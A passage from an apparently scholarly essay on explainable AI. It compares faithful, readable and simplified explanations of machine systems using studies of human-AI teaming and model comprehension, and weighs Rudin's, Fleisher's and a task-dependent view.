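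Editing the tree helped in the optional kitchen, where group 1 outscored groups 3 and 4, but did not help significantly in the other kitchen. A faithful description may be more useful to a person who can change the machine than to one who can only adjust to it. But editing also changed the teammate, so group 1 may have scored higher without understanding it better.

People paired with the neural network did best overall, beating all the other groups in the first kitchen and all except the editing group in the second. The network had also scored higher than the tree in simulations before the study, by 403 to 315 in the first kitchen and 295 to 171 in the second. It had trained with a varied set of partners, while the tree had trained with one other agent, so the two differed in more than the tree's readable format. In the optional kitchen, a simple hand-written strategy for two cooperating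 agents scored 408 in simulation, well above what people achieved with any of the teammates.

### Must an explanation be faithful?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should not rely on explanations of black boxes, systems nobody can read, for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and people cannot tell which. Rudin therefore recommends building a readable model from the start.

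The evidence supports Rudin's warning. In the forbidden-trait task, less faithful explanations were wrong about the fact participants were looking for. The high-fidelity rules that led law students to trust Lakkaraju and Bastani's biased bail classifier were also wrong about the fact the students needed.

Rudin's argument has a gap, though, because an explanation can be smaller than the system without being wrong about what the operator needs. The five-state model could not replace the gearbox, but its predictions of what the lever will do are never wrong. The argument applies to surrogates that are meant to reproduce a system's decisions and sometimes fail, but not to a sound, incomplete model, provided that the operator knows what the model leaves out.

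Readable models, the recommended remedy, also help people less than one might hope. The temporal-logic rules and the cooking teammate's tree were both readable and exact, but people misjudged the rules and scored no better when they could see the tree. Paleja and colleagues started from a position close to Rudin's, that teamwork with machines cannot succeed in the real world without readable models, but their readable teammate performed worse than a neural network. This does not refute Rudin, since the cooking task had no serious stakes and specialists can inspect a readable policy before anyone uses it. It does mean that a readable model may perform worse and that its operators may need help to understand it.

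### Can a false model give understanding?

Philosophers of science have long noted that some models are useful even though their users know they are false. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but at ordinary pressures this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related. The assumptions help because they remove details that make little difference. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that simplified explanations of AI systems can give understanding in the same way, and that imperfect fidelity is therefore no reason to reject them.

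The robust explanation in the alien study comes closest to testing this view experimentally. It replaced a wavy relationship with a straight one, and people who had it judged the effect of a large change better than people with a sparse explanation. People given an explanation of the same kind did significantly worse when they had to find a small influence. This fits Fleisher's account, in which a simplification is harmless only if what it distorts makes little difference to what the person wants to understand.

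Kieras and Bovair's control panel is another case, because its starship physics was invented but the connections people needed were true. By contrast, the single-feature explanations in the music study distorted the reason for choosing a song, which they were supposed to explain, and people stopped trusting them.

A physicist who uses an idealisation such as the ideal gas law knows that it is false and roughly when it fails. By contrast, Kulesza and colleagues' participants did not know that one feature stood in for 100 trees, and the alien doctors were given weights presented as a researcher's best understanding. None of these experiments compared the same simplification with and without a statement of when it fails. Fleisher's view is therefore plausible but largely untested for operators, who would need that statement most when the machine enters a situation the simplification does not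 cover.

### Does the task decide?

A third position is that the task determines what an explanation must get right, and that neither fidelity nor simplicity is good in itself. Nofshin and colleagues illustrate this with a bank's loan system. A rejected applicant wants to know the few factors that would change the decision, while an employee checking whether the system used gender illegally needs an explanation that shows even the smallest influence accurately.

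This position fits the experiments best. It explains why the best explanation varied by task, and why the full tree helped people who watched a robot but not people who were building under time pressure. It also allows that the other two positions are right for some purposes. A person checking a system for forbidden behaviour needs the fidelity that Rudin asks for, and someone who wants to know the general effect of a change can use the kind of simplification that Fleisher defends.

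Knowing that the answer depends on the task is of little use to a designer unless someone can predict what a given task needs. Simulated users are one way to try to predict this, but the predictions only partly matched the results with real people. The description of a task also has to include how much time people have and what they already know, because both changed the results.

Operators also rarely have just one task. The same person may have to predict a vehicle's next move at a glance, work out what a new setting would do, and later check whether the vehicle ignored a restricted zone. In the alien study, a different explanation worked best for each of these three kinds of question. A system could offer all three, but the operator would have to choose the right one each time. Even with only one explanation, three of Nofshin and colleagues' participants used its weights in a way that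 would have worked for predicting a diagnosis but not for the task they had.
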